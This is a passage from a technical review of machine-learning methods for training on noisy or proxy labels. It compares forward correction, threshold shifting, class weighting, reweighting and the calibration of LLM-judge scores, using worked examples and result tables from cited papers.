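| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 29.4 | 67.3 |
| No correction | 42.6 | 53.7 |
| Forward correction, T estimated without true labels | 23.0 | 51.9 |
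| Forward correction, T from a confusion matrix | 14.2 | 37.5 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 6.9 | 30.2 |

The confusion-matrix version loses information because it counts the network's top choice for each trusted example instead of averaging its probabilities. If 30% of cats are labelled "dog", a good network still ranks "cat" first for every cat, so the count shows no errors. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct 30%. In one CIFAR-100 test with 5% trusted data, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved the result by only 0.96 points, so the estimate was already good enough.

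Averaging predicted probabilities gives biased estimates of the proxy's error rates when the input leaves the outcome uncertain. The method assumes that, once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the proxy label. This holds for clear photographs, because the image determines the class, but not for next year's health. Suppose the proxy wrongly marks 10% of healthy patients as ill (a = 0.1) and misses 40% of ill patients (b = 0.4), and the patients who became ill had an average true posterior of 0.8. Their average proxy posterior is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the method estimates b as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 rather than 0.4. A developer with both labels for each patient should estimate the rates by counting instead.

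Gains are also smaller in tests with more realistic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues took labels from a half-trained network that was right only 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 1% trusted data (500 images), Gold Loss Correction had an error of 26.9%, against 28.3% with no correction. With 10%, the errors were 19.2% and 25.9%. On Clothing1M, a million images from shopping websites, Patrini and colleagues used 50,000 human-checked images to estimate T. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Continuing to train the corrected network on the human labels raised it to 80.4%. Patrini and colleagues did not try this with an uncorrected network, so the experiment does not show how much the correction contributed to the final score.

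T can also be re-estimated during training. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proxy labels when the network confidently predicts a different class. This changes the error rates, so the method estimates T from a small clean batch at every step, and training still allows for errors in the replaced labels. With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 80% of labels randomly flipped, it scored 79.5%, against 67.4% for Gold Loss Correction. With 40% of labels moved to similar classes, the scores were 90.4% and 89.8%. On Clothing1M it scored 77.8%, and 77.1% without label replacement, so most of its advantage over forward correction did not depend on changing labels.

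### Correcting the output after training

Using the equation for the posteriors requires no change to training. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) trains on the proxy labels as they are and corrects the model's probabilities at prediction time. For a yes-or-no question, the developer subtracts a from the proxy probability of "yes" and b from that of "no", then picks the larger result. In the earlier case with a proxy posterior of 0.40, "yes" gets 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and "no" gets 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the answer is "yes", as with the threshold of 0.35. Dividing by 1 − a − b is unnecessary because it would not change which result is larger.

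The rule extends to many classes if errors are equally likely to land in a given class from any other class. Other error patterns require solving η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x) for η(x), which can give negative probabilities when the estimates are imprecise. A correction made after training is easy to revise, since a developer who obtains better error rates can apply them without retraining. But it relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a network has memorised its labels and gives nearly every case a probability close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 will change very few answers.

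### Forward correction with the exact matrix

Researchers long blamed the disappointing results of forward correction on poor estimates of T. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by supplying the exact matrix. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of their usual 120. Early on, forward correction gave higher accuracy than uncorrected training, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy then fell to the same level as uncorrected training, so the correction had only delayed the damage from the wrong labels.

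The proof that forward correction works assumes unlimited data, in which each kind of input appears with many proxy labels. In a real training set, each image usually appears with one label, and a large network can fit each image separately. The loss for a single example is minus the logarithm of a weighted average of the entries in one column of T, with the network's class probabilities as the weights. This loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest entry. In the two-class example, the column is (0.6, 0.1) for a positive proxy label and (0.4, 0.9) for a negative one, so the loss is lowest when the network is certain that the true label matches the proxy label. The network therefore ends up copying the proxy labels, even though T is exact.

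The early improvement has an explanation too. At each step, forward correction pulls the network towards the probability that the true label is positive given both the proxy label and the network's current prediction. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to "positive" and the proxy label is negative. The target is

(0.4 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.40,

whereas ordinary training would pull towards 0. But the target moves with the prediction. Once the prediction has fallen to 0.5, the target is 0.31, and at 0.2 it is 0.10. If no similar examples pull the other way, repeated steps bring the prediction down to 0.

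Feng and colleagues calculate that, if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, accuracy approaches (1 − ρ)(1 − δ) with or without the correction. Here ρ is the share of wrong labels and δ is the average chance that the true label is not the most likely one. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 47.5%. The formula describes an idealised training set that contains every possible input once. A real network can do better on new images by generalising from others, so the formula is better at explaining why the two methods converge than at predicting the accuracy they converge to.

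When errors run mainly in one direction, forward correction can keep an advantage even after the network memorises the proxy labels. A network that has fully minimised the loss assigns each example to the true class most likely to produce its proxy label. If 60% of every class moves to the next class's label, this rule is right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for copying the proxy label. This, along with shorter training of 120 to 150 epochs, may partly explain why Patrini and colleagues saw no collapse. The rule can also do harm. In an example from Feng and colleagues, 45% of birds and 40% of dogs are labelled "dog", so a memorising network classifies everything labelled "dog" as a bird, including the actual dogs.

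Two further experiments support the explanation. Forward correction became steadily more accurate as the number of independent noisy labels per image rose from one to ten, and it approached the accuracy of a method that knew which labels were correct. When the researchers trained only a linear classifier on frozen, pre-trained features, which makes memorisation harder, forward correction clearly beat plain training at high noise rates. Its probabilities also better matched how often its predictions were right.

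### Replies to the memorisation problem

Defenders of forward correction can accept this diagnosis and change how the network trains. Feng and colleagues themselves combined forward correction with pre-training and *Mixup*, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. One version freezes the pre-trained features, and the other keeps training them. For comparison, they include DivideMix, which separates clean-looking examples from suspicious ones.

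| Test accuracy | No correction | Forward only | With frozen features and Mixup | With trainable features and Mixup | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random errors | 79.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% random errors | 42.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% errors between similar classes | 85.0% | 87.2% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random errors | 46.7% | 46.6% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
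| Clothing1M | 69.0% | 69.8% | 61.9% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

Both versions can improve greatly on forward correction alone, but neither is best in every case. Freezing the features helps most when nearly all the labels are wrong, but it lowers accuracy on Clothing1M.

Another option is to stop training before the network memorises the label errors. This does not necessarily require true labels, because a developer can calculate the forward-corrected loss on held-out proxy-labelled examples, as Patrini and colleagues point out. Toner and Storkey's *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) instead sets a lower bound on the training loss. Noisy labels are partly unpredictable, which limits how low any model's loss on new data can be. If 20% of binary labels are flipped at random and the true classes are otherwise certain, that limit is about 0.50. A memorising network with forward correction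 can reach 0.22 on its training data, so a training loss below 0.50 is a sign that it has begun to fit the errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues responded directly to Feng and colleagues in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026). Their method keeps forward correction and adds a term to the loss. For each training example, they calculate the probability of every possible true class given the proxy label and the network's prediction, as in the moving-target example. If the most probable class differs from the proxy label, the new term pushes the network to score that class above every other class by a set margin. The push is stronger when the gap in probability between the two most probable classes is larger.

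Take a negative proxy label with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. If the network gives 0.9 to "positive", the probability that the true label is positive is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. The gap between the two classes' probabilities is 0.6, so the term pushes strongly towards "positive". If the network gives 0.7, the probability is 0.51 and the gap is only 0.02, so the term has almost no effect. The term therefore encourages the network to keep disagreeing with a label that is probably wrong.

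Zhang and colleagues compared the replies over 200 epochs, giving every method the exact matrix:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% random | CIFAR-10, 80% random | CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | CIFAR-100, 50% random | CIFAR-100, 80% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, full training | 89.1% | 68.4% | 87.5% | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Forward, stopped early | 90.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| Forward, Mixup and stopped early | 90.9% | 73.7% | 88.8% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
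| Forward with a loss floor | 90.4% | 71.7% | not tested | 55.8% | 27.4% |
| Forward with the margin term | 91.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The margin term improves accuracy by 2.5 to 7.0 points over full-length forward correction, but by only 0.7 to 2.5 points over the version with Mixup and early stopping. It adds 6.4% to the training time. It also helped when T was estimated. With 80% random label errors on CIFAR-10, training with one estimator reached 66.7% accuracy without the margin term and 71.6% with it.

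These results are a good but incomplete answer to the practical objection. The runs lasted a quarter as long as those of Feng and colleagues, so they do not show whether the margin term prevents the eventual collapse or only delays it. The researchers also used 1,000 clean images to choose their settings, and they offer no new guarantee about the true error. If the network is confidently wrong, the margin term reinforces the mistake. With the exact matrix, 3.2% of the term's total push went towards wrong classes, and with an estimated matrix up to 6.8% did.

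On CIFAR-100N, whose labels come from human annotators, the margin term raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.0%. The previous section's linear classifier on DINOv2 features scored 83.2% on the same dataset with no correction, although DINOv2 is a much larger network with far more pre-training.

None of these replies helps if a single matrix describes the errors poorly, as when T varies with the input. For example, forward correction failed on the Adult census task, where the proxy was a different attribute rather than a corrupted copy of the true label. A clean set can still be useful in such cases for testing directly which changes to a finished model improve its predictions of the true label.

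## The case for shifting a finished model against a small clean set

The simplest way to shift a finished model is to move its threshold. The developer runs the model on the clean examples, tries each possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the fewest errors on the true labels.

If the noise is class-conditional and the clean set is large, this search finds the corrected threshold from the previous section, (1 + a − b)/2, without estimating a or b. The formula doesn't apply to other forms of noise, but the search still finds the best single cut-off for that model. The risk is also small, because the original cut-off is one of the candidates and so the tuned model cannot do worse than the original on the clean set. It can do worse on new cases only if the clean sample is unrepresentative.

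The chance of choosing the better of two cut-offs from a clean set depends on the cases that score between them, since all other cases get the same answer either way. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.35, 10% of cases score in between, and 60% of those are truly positive, so the lower cut-off is more accurate. A clean set of 350 cases has about 35 in that range, and the lower cut-off will be chosen if most of them are positive, which happens about 89% of the time. With 1,400 cases, this rises to about 99%.

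### Threshold tuning compared with retraining

*Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) compared threshold tuning with a more elaborate method on two proxy-label tasks. On Adult, a dataset of American census records, the task was to predict whether a person is female, and the training label was whether the person is a wife. On a dataset from an internet company, the task was to predict whether two descriptions refer to the same business, and the training label was whether they share a phone number.

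| Test error | No correction | Tuned threshold | Retrained, hinge loss | Retrained, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33.3% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Business matching | 34.0% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 23.6% |

Their own method uses the clean set to decide how heavily to penalise errors on proxy positives and on proxy negatives. It repeats three steps:

1. Make 1,000 small random changes to the model's parameters, and record how each one affects the average loss on proxy positives, the average loss on proxy negatives and the error on the clean set.
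2. Fit a linear relation to these records, which estimates how much the clean-set error would fall if either loss fell.
3. Set new targets for the two losses accordingly, and retrain the model to meet them.

Jiang and colleagues ran 250 rounds of this. On business matching, tuning one threshold achieved 86% of the best retrained model's improvement and beat the version with hinge loss. The sigmoid loss tracks the number of errors more closely than hinge loss does, but their convergence proof doesn't cover it because the proof requires convex losses. They concluded that anyone who proposes a method for optimising a custom metric should have to compare it with post-shifting.

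None of the methods did well on the Adult dataset. About a third of the people in it are women, so always predicting "male" would give roughly the same error as the uncorrected model. Most of the women are not wives, and training a model to identify wives provides little signal for scoring unmarried women higher than men.

The clean sets may not have been small. In another experiment on the same datasets, Jiang and colleagues used two ninths of the data for validation. The same split here would give about 7,200 true labels for Adult and 2,600 for business matching.

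### Weights that vary with the input

A single threshold applies the same correction to every input. Hiranandani and colleagues developed a method that can correct different groups of inputs differently, still without retraining. It gives each class i a weight W_i(x) at each input x and multiplies the model's probabilities by these weights. For a metric such as accuracy, the method has five steps:

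1. The developer chooses L *basis functions*, φ¹ to φᴸ, each of which measures, from 0 to 1, how far an input belongs to some group. One might equal 1 for people who work in the private sector and 0 for everyone else. The simplest choice is a single function that equals 1 for every input.
2. The weight for class i is a sum of these functions, W_i(x) = Σ α_i^ℓ φ^ℓ(x). With m classes, this leaves L × m unknown coefficients α.
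3. The weights should make the proxy-labelled data imitate the clean set. For any classifier, take the training examples on which its prediction matches the proxy label, add up their weights for that class, and divide by the total number of training examples. The result should equal the classifier's accuracy on true labels.
4. To find the coefficients, the developer builds L × m *probing classifiers*. Each one predicts a fixed class for some or all of the inputs in one group and otherwise follows an existing base classifier. Measuring a probe on both datasets gives one linear equation in the unknown α, and solving all the equations together gives the coefficients.
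5. The final classifier predicts the class with the largest value of W_i(x) · η̃_i(x), where η̃_i(x) is the model's estimated probability of proxy class i.

The procedure needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on a large network that would take a lot of compute to retrain. With two classes and two groups, it takes four probes and four equations.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one basis function, equal to 1 everywhere, and the metric is accuracy. In the clean set, 30% of cases are positive, but only 15% of the proxy labels are. The first probe always predicts "yes". It matches 15% of the proxy labels and 30% of the true ones, so 0.15 · α₁ = 0.30 and α₁ = 2. The second probe always predicts "no", which gives 0.85 · α₀ = 0.70 and α₀ ≈ 0.82. With these probes, each class's weight is its true share divided by its proxy share.

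The final classifier outputs "yes" when 2η̃ is greater than 0.82(1 − η̃), or equivalently when η̃ is above 0.29. Suppose the proxy misses half of the positives and never flags a negative (a = 0, b = 0.5), which fits the two shares. The exact threshold for η̃ is then 0.25. Without a correction, the model would never output "yes", because the proxy posterior cannot exceed 0.5. The weights remove most of the error, but the classifier still misclassifies cases with a true posterior between 0.5 and 0.58.

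The remaining error comes from having only one weight per class. Inverting the full transition matrix gives a score of 2η̃ for "yes" and (1 − η̃) − η̃ for "no". The second score subtracts the proxy probability of "yes" because, for each positive the proxy labels "yes", it labels another positive "no". A single weight on "no" can multiply 1 − η̃ but cannot subtract from it. Hiranandani and colleagues describe an extension with a weight for every pair of classes, which can represent the full inverse. It needs L × m² probes, or 100 for ten classes and one basis function. They did not use it in their experiments.

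In this example, tuning the threshold directly would be simpler and better. Any pair of constant weights is equivalent to some threshold, and with enough clean labels the direct search would find 0.25. The weights are more useful when there are many classes, the correction should differ between groups, or the metric is more complicated than accuracy.

### Metrics such as the G-mean

The linear equations work only for a metric that adds up separate scores for each class. The G-mean multiplies the recalls, so Hiranandani and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces a curved objective with a linear approximation. In each round, they measure the current classifier on the clean set, calculate how much one more correct prediction in each class would raise the metric, and find the weights W for those values. They then add the resulting shifted classifier to a mixture of the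 earlier ones.

For the G-mean with m classes, the value of class i is G/(m · C_i), where C_i is the share of all cases that belong to class i and get the right prediction. For the 1,000 patients in the first section's table, G is 0.8 and the shares are 0.04 for those who needed care and 0.76 for the others, so the values are 10 and 0.53. Correctly identifying one more patient who needed care is therefore worth as much as 19 more correct predictions among the others.

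The final mixture picks one of its classifiers at random for each case, so two identical patients could get different answers. A hospital might not accept this, but there are ways to replace the mixture with a fixed rule that performs about as well.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that some choice of coefficients makes the weighted proxy data reproduce every classifier's true score to within a small error ν. Hiranandani and colleagues note that this holds for label noise with a diagonal transition matrix T. But each row of T adds up to 1, so a diagonal T describes a proxy that is always right. Once the proxy makes errors, one constant weight per class is only an approximation, as in the worked example. Weights that vary freely with the input could be exact, with W_i(x) = η_i(x)/η̃_i(x) when the metric is accuracy, but finding them would be as hard as finding the true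 posterior. The basis functions are a compromise between constant weights and freely varying ones.

Under this assumption, Hiranandani and colleagues bound the error in the coefficients. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on the number of clean labels, n, is

L^(3/2) · m / (γ² · c · √n).

Here c is the lowest true score of any probe. The quantity γ describes how well each probe isolates its own group and class, and it cannot exceed the share of training examples that are in that group and have that proxy label. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many clean labels. Doubling the number of groups takes eight times as many to keep the error the same, and even more if the smaller groups reduce γ. So a developer with a few hundred true labels can use only a few groups.

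The bound depends on the classifiers' flexibility only through a term that shrinks as the proxy-labelled data grows. This is the theoretical case for shifting a large network with a small clean set, because the clean labels only have to determine a few coefficients. But no amount of clean data removes the term in ν. A second bound, on the performance of the final classifier, also includes the average error in the model's estimate of the proxy posterior. In line with this, shifted models on Adult became more accurate as the base model's probabilities improved.

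The constants in the bounds are unspecified, so the bounds cannot be used to calculate how many labels are needed. One experiment gives a rough idea. Hiranandani and colleagues trained a gender classifier on the faces of younger people and shifted it for older ones, which is a change of population rather than of label. Shifting generally beat fine-tuning, but it overfitted when there were only 100 clean images.

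### The two label experiments

For CIFAR-10, Hiranandani and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in five classes: trucks became cars, birds became planes, deer became horses, and cats and dogs swapped labels. They kept 1,000 correctly labelled images as the clean set. On Adult, the task was to predict whether a person is male, and the proxy was whether the person is a husband. The clean set was 1% of the original training data, about 350 people.

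The "tuned class weights" in the table are constants, one per class, found by direct search on the clean set. Importance weighting gives more weight to training examples that resemble the clean set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Adult G-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels, no correction | 58.2% | 0.654 |
| Clean labels only | 38.6% | 0.394 |
| Clean labels only, trained for the G-mean | not tested | 0.652 |
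| Learning to reweight | 65.1% | 0.668 |
| Importance weighting | not tested | 0.662 |
| Tuned class weights | 73.3% | 0.672 |
| Forward correction, estimated T | 75.7% | 0.214 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.9% | 0.631 |
| Retraining method of Jiang and colleagues | not tested | 0.682 |
| Full weighting method | 78.1% | 0.685 |

On CIFAR-10, the full method had the highest accuracy, but its 1.2-point lead over fine-tuning is uncertain because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across five random splits. The comparison with forward correction depends on how the matrix T is estimated. Hiranandani and colleagues estimated it without true labels, and report that accuracy dropped notably when they used the clean images instead. This is surprising, since Hendrycks and colleagues got good results from estimating T with trusted data.

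The pattern of label errors explains why constant class weights can correct at most nine of the ten classes. A model that has learned the proxy posterior perfectly gives a clear photograph of a bird a probability of 0.4 for "bird" and 0.6 for "plane", and gives a plane probabilities of 0 and 1. Any weight on "bird" more than 1.5 times the weight on "plane" gets both right. No constant weights work for both cats and dogs. The model gives a cat probabilities of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", and gives a dog 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Getting the cats right requires a weight on "cat" more than 1.5 times the weight on "dog", and getting the dogs right requires the reverse. Weights that vary with the input can do better by favouring "cat" near images known to be cats, and in cross-validation the full method was more accurate with ten basis functions of this kind.

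Using the whole inverse matrix solves the cat and dog problem. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021) train on the proxy labels as usual, multiply the predicted probabilities by the inverse of Tᵀ, and choose the class with the largest result. For two classes, this gives the same answers as Novello and Tonello's subtraction rule. With the same pattern of label changes on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 83.5% when the matrix was known exactly, while forward correction reached 87.0%. When they estimated the matrix by Patrini and colleagues' method, both corrections scored 75.5%, so retraining with forward correction brought no benefit.

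Zhang, Lee and Agarwal also prove that the excess error of their rule is at most a constant times the product of the average error in the proxy posterior and the size of T⁻¹, measured by its largest singular value. This size grows without limit as T approaches a matrix with no inverse, which happens in the two-class case as a + b approaches 1. In simulations, reaching the same accuracy generally took more training data when the noise matrix had a larger inverse.

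### How much the Adult result shows

The Adult experiment is closer to a real proxy problem than the CIFAR-10 one, but the gain is small. The G-mean rose from 0.654 to 0.685, which would be a rise in recall from 65.4% to 68.5% if recall were the same for men and women. Tuned class weights account for 0.018 of that gain. The full method adds the other 0.013, which is no larger than the standard deviation of the simpler method's results. The full method beat the retraining method of Jiang and colleagues by only 0.003, but it ran five times as fast.

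A model trained directly for the G-mean on the 350 clean labels alone scored 0.652. Training on 32,000 uncorrected proxy labels gave about the same score. Combining the two was slightly better than using either alone.

The choice of groups may have limited the gain. The available basis functions divided people by private employment and income, but the proxy misses every man who is not a husband, so its errors depend on marriage. Groups based on age or household type might have captured more of this pattern.

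The experiment better supports the claim that shifting is safe. Forward correction lowered the G-mean to 0.214, which means recall for at least one sex was 21% or lower. All the shifted models did better than the uncorrected one because the developer had chosen the shift by its results on true labels.

The benefit was larger in a third experiment, also on Adult, which predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. The metric combined the recalls of both income classes among men and among women. The income labels were correct, but the model had no access to anyone's sex. The score was 0.736 without correction, 0.812 with one tuned threshold and 0.822 with the full method, which used "husband" and "wife" among its basis functions. The threshold alone produced 88% of the gain, much as it did on business matching. A developer should probably tune a threshold first and add groups only if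 they improve results on clean labels held back from the tuning.

### The limit set by ranking

With two classes and constant positive weights, the shifted model answers "yes" when W₁ · η̃(x) is greater than W₀ · (1 − η̃(x)). This is the same as

η̃(x) > W₀/(W₀ + W₁).

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the result is a single cut-off on the original scores for any choice of weights. The shift therefore cannot change the order of the cases, and neither can a correction with one pair of error rates.

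In the two invented patient groups from the first section, high spending misses 20% and 40% of the seriously ill, and a = 0.05 in both. A patient in the first group with a 50% chance of serious illness has a proxy posterior of 0.425. A patient in the second group with a 60% chance has a proxy posterior of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.38. If a hospital uses a single cut-off on the proxy posterior and raises it to save places, it will drop the second patient before the first, although the second is more likely to become seriously ill.

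Separate thresholds can fix this error. With one basis function for each group, the ideal cut-offs are 0.425 for the first group and 0.325 for the second, so the first patient is exactly at the cut-off and the second is well above it. But the developer must know which group each patient belongs to and have enough clean labels in both. Separate thresholds also leave the order of patients within each group unchanged, so errors that depend on distance from a clinic or trust in doctors remain unless the developer also defines groups by those factors.

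Before choosing a correction, a developer can check how serious the problem is by calculating the AUC on the clean set. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example whose true label is positive scores higher than one whose true label is negative. Moving the threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, but leaves the AUC unchanged. If the AUC is low, the developer needs different scores, which require group-specific weights, more training or a better proxy.

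A simulation by Jiang and colleagues shows the same limit without any label errors. They placed a cluster of positives between two clusters of negatives and trained a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line. Changing the threshold, which slides the line without rotating it, raised the G-mean from 0 to 0.15. Their retraining method could also rotate the line and reached a G-mean of 0.20.

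### Shifting the scores of AI judges

Much of the recent work on post-shifting concerns LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Developers use a judge's grades as a cheaper proxy for human grades, and they often cannot retrain the judge when it is a commercial model.

The most detailed of these tests, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), compared 33 judge configurations with the ratings of workers experienced in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. When a worker rated one response above another, the median judge agreed on the order 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Judges agreed much less with the workers on how high the ratings should be. On the 4,501 test ratings, workers accepted 61.1% of responses, while the judges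 accepted from 3.0% to 97.9%.

Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated the scores with *isotonic regression*, which maps each score to a new value using any curve that never slopes downwards. This is more flexible than moving a threshold, but it cannot reverse the order of two responses. It reduced the average bias of almost every judge to 0.003 points or less. Yet the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the rest is disagreement among workers, which no correction could predict, but the amount is unknown because each response had only one rating.

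The results also show that developers should calibrate the exact quantity they plan to use. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the curve to average ratings and then counted scores of 7 or more, the estimated share of acceptable responses was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Fitting the curve to the probability of acceptance reduced the error in the overall share to 0.1 points or less. But assigning every response the same probability, taken from the human labels, worked about as well without a judge. A correct overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a corrected proxy distinguishes good cases from bad ones.

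Other studies of judges support using simple corrections when labels are scarce. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several ways of adjusting a judge panel's combined scores and found that the most reliable default was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two parameters. Isotonic regression and an unregularised three-parameter curve overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that simple ways of combining judges often capture most of the useful signal. Tables with an entry for every combination of verdicts become worthwhile only when there are enough labels to fill them. The choice of L in Hiranandani and colleagues' bound involves the same trade-off.

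Fitting a curve directly to true labels can also be more stable than estimating the error rates and inverting them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the two for estimating the average quality of a system's answers. The inversion divides by 1 − a − b, which was about 0.44 for the judge in question, so small errors in the estimated rates more than doubled. With a fixed number of human labels, estimates were also better when the labels were drawn from a larger set of judged answers, which is affordable because a judge's score cost about one-sixteenth as much as a human label.

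### Editing the model instead of its scores

Shifting a model's scores cannot repair a wrong order, so some researchers change the finished model itself. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an edit that needs neither clean labels nor the original training data. The developer collects a small set of examples and deliberately mislabels them in the way the original labels are thought to be wrong. Training the finished model briefly on this set makes its errors worse. The developer then subtracts some multiple of the resulting parameter changes from the finished model's original parameters.

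Mozafari and colleagues report that this recovers a large fraction of the accuracy lost to label noise. Unlike a new threshold, the edit can change how cases are ranked. But the developer must be able to imitate the errors. That is easy when labels are flipped at random or cats are labelled as dogs. It is much harder when the proxy is medical spending, because the developer would need to know which patients' illnesses the proxy misses.

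If the training data is still available, a finished model can also help find the wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each training example would change each of the model's parameters relative to the others. They flag an example if this pattern fits better with its label switched to the most similar other class. The check works even when the network has memorised the wrong labels, and it uses no clean set. On image datasets, retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average, so most of the benefit requires a second round of training.

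The check is weaker when the wrong label is close to the right one. On CIFAR-100N, Li and colleagues detected 54% of the errors that crossed between broad categories, such as an animal labelled as a vehicle, but only 28% of those within a category. Systematic errors in a proxy could be even harder to find. If most of the seriously ill patients in a group have low spending, their records help define the typical "healthy" example, so the check flags few of them.

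## The case for reweighting the training data with clean labels as a guide

Adding a constant to a model's scores after training doesn't change the order of the cases, so a developer who needs a different order has to change what the model learns. Reweighting retrains the model on the same proxy labels but counts some examples more than others. If many low-spending patients in one group are ill, the developer can give their "healthy" labels less weight, and the model will learn to score similar patients higher.

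### Importance weighting

The classical method, *importance weighting*, gives each example the weight

w(x, y) = p_true(x, y)/p_proxy(x, y).

Here p_true(x, y) is the probability of input x occurring with label y when the labels are true, and p_proxy(x, y) is the same probability in the proxy-labelled data. Weighting makes the average of any loss ℓ correct, because p_proxy cancels:

Σ p_proxy(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(x, y) = Σ p_true(x, y) · ℓ(x, y).

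If the two datasets have the same mix of inputs and differ only in their labels, the weight is η(x)/η̃(x) for a positive label and (1 − η(x))/(1 − η̃(x)) for a negative one. For the two patients whom the proxy ranked in the wrong order in the previous section, the weights are:

| | True posterior | Proxy posterior | Weight on "high spending" | Weight on "low spending" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.50 | 0.425 | 1.176 | 0.870 |
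| Second patient | 0.60 | 0.380 | 1.579 | 0.645 |

Suppose 1,000 training examples resemble the second patient. Of these, 380 have a positive proxy label and 620 a negative one. After weighting, they count as 380 × 1.579 = 600 positives and 620 × 0.645 = 400 negatives, which are the true proportions. If a model's loss is 0.2 on a positive label and 1.0 on a negative one, weighting changes its average loss from 0.70 to 0.52, the same as on the true labels. A model that fits the weighted data scores the first patient 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the second now ranks higher.

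The weights depend on η(x), which the developer is trying to learn. Practical methods therefore use the clean set to approximate the ratio or to find other weights that work.

### Cases the proxy data lack

Weighting only rescales existing examples, so it cannot add a combination of input and label that occurs in the true population but never in the proxy data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss is then too low for every classifier, because it leaves out the missing cases. This can make the chosen classifier no better than guessing. In one of the paper's examples, the training data cover only the left half of a square, where the top is one class and the bottom the other. The classes are reversed in the right half, so a classifier that extends the left-hand pattern gets half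 of all cases wrong.

Their remedy divides the clean set in two. It uses the clean examples that resemble the training data to guide the weights, and adds the rest directly to the training data. They tested this on handwritten digits that were all red in training but red, green or blue in the test, with two clean examples of each digit. Importance weighting alone reached 39.5% accuracy, and dividing the clean set raised accuracy to 93.9%.

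This remedy is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a proxy usually changes the labels rather than the inputs. In the Adult task from the previous section, unmarried men are common in the data but never have the label "husband". If the inputs reveal marital status, the data therefore contain no positive example of an unmarried man. Fang and colleagues consider such gaps very rare and acknowledge that they would be hard to detect. The gaps may be more common with proxy labels, since a proxy can miss a whole group.

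### Learning to reweight

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, do not estimate the ratio at all. At each training step, they give weight to the noisy examples that would reduce the loss on the clean set:

1. Draw a batch of noisy examples and a batch of clean ones, and give each noisy example a provisional weight ε_i, starting at zero.
2. Write a trial update as a function of these weights, θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σ ε_i ∇f_i(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size and ∇f_i(θ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
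3. Calculate the average loss on the clean batch after the trial update.
4. Differentiate the clean loss with respect to each ε_i at zero. The result is −α times the dot product of example i's gradient and the clean gradient. If it is negative, giving the example more weight would lower the clean loss.
5. Reverse the signs, replace any negative values with zero, and scale the rest to add up to one.
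6. Discard the trial update and take a real step from θ using these weights.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the clean gradient is (2, 1). Three noisy examples have gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), so their dot products with the clean gradient are 3, 1 and −2. Their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Without the clipping in step 5, the third example would have a negative weight, and training would push its loss up, which tends to be unstable.

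The table shows test accuracy when 40% of labels are wrong. The wrong labels are either random or all a single "background" class, as when annotators overlook objects.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
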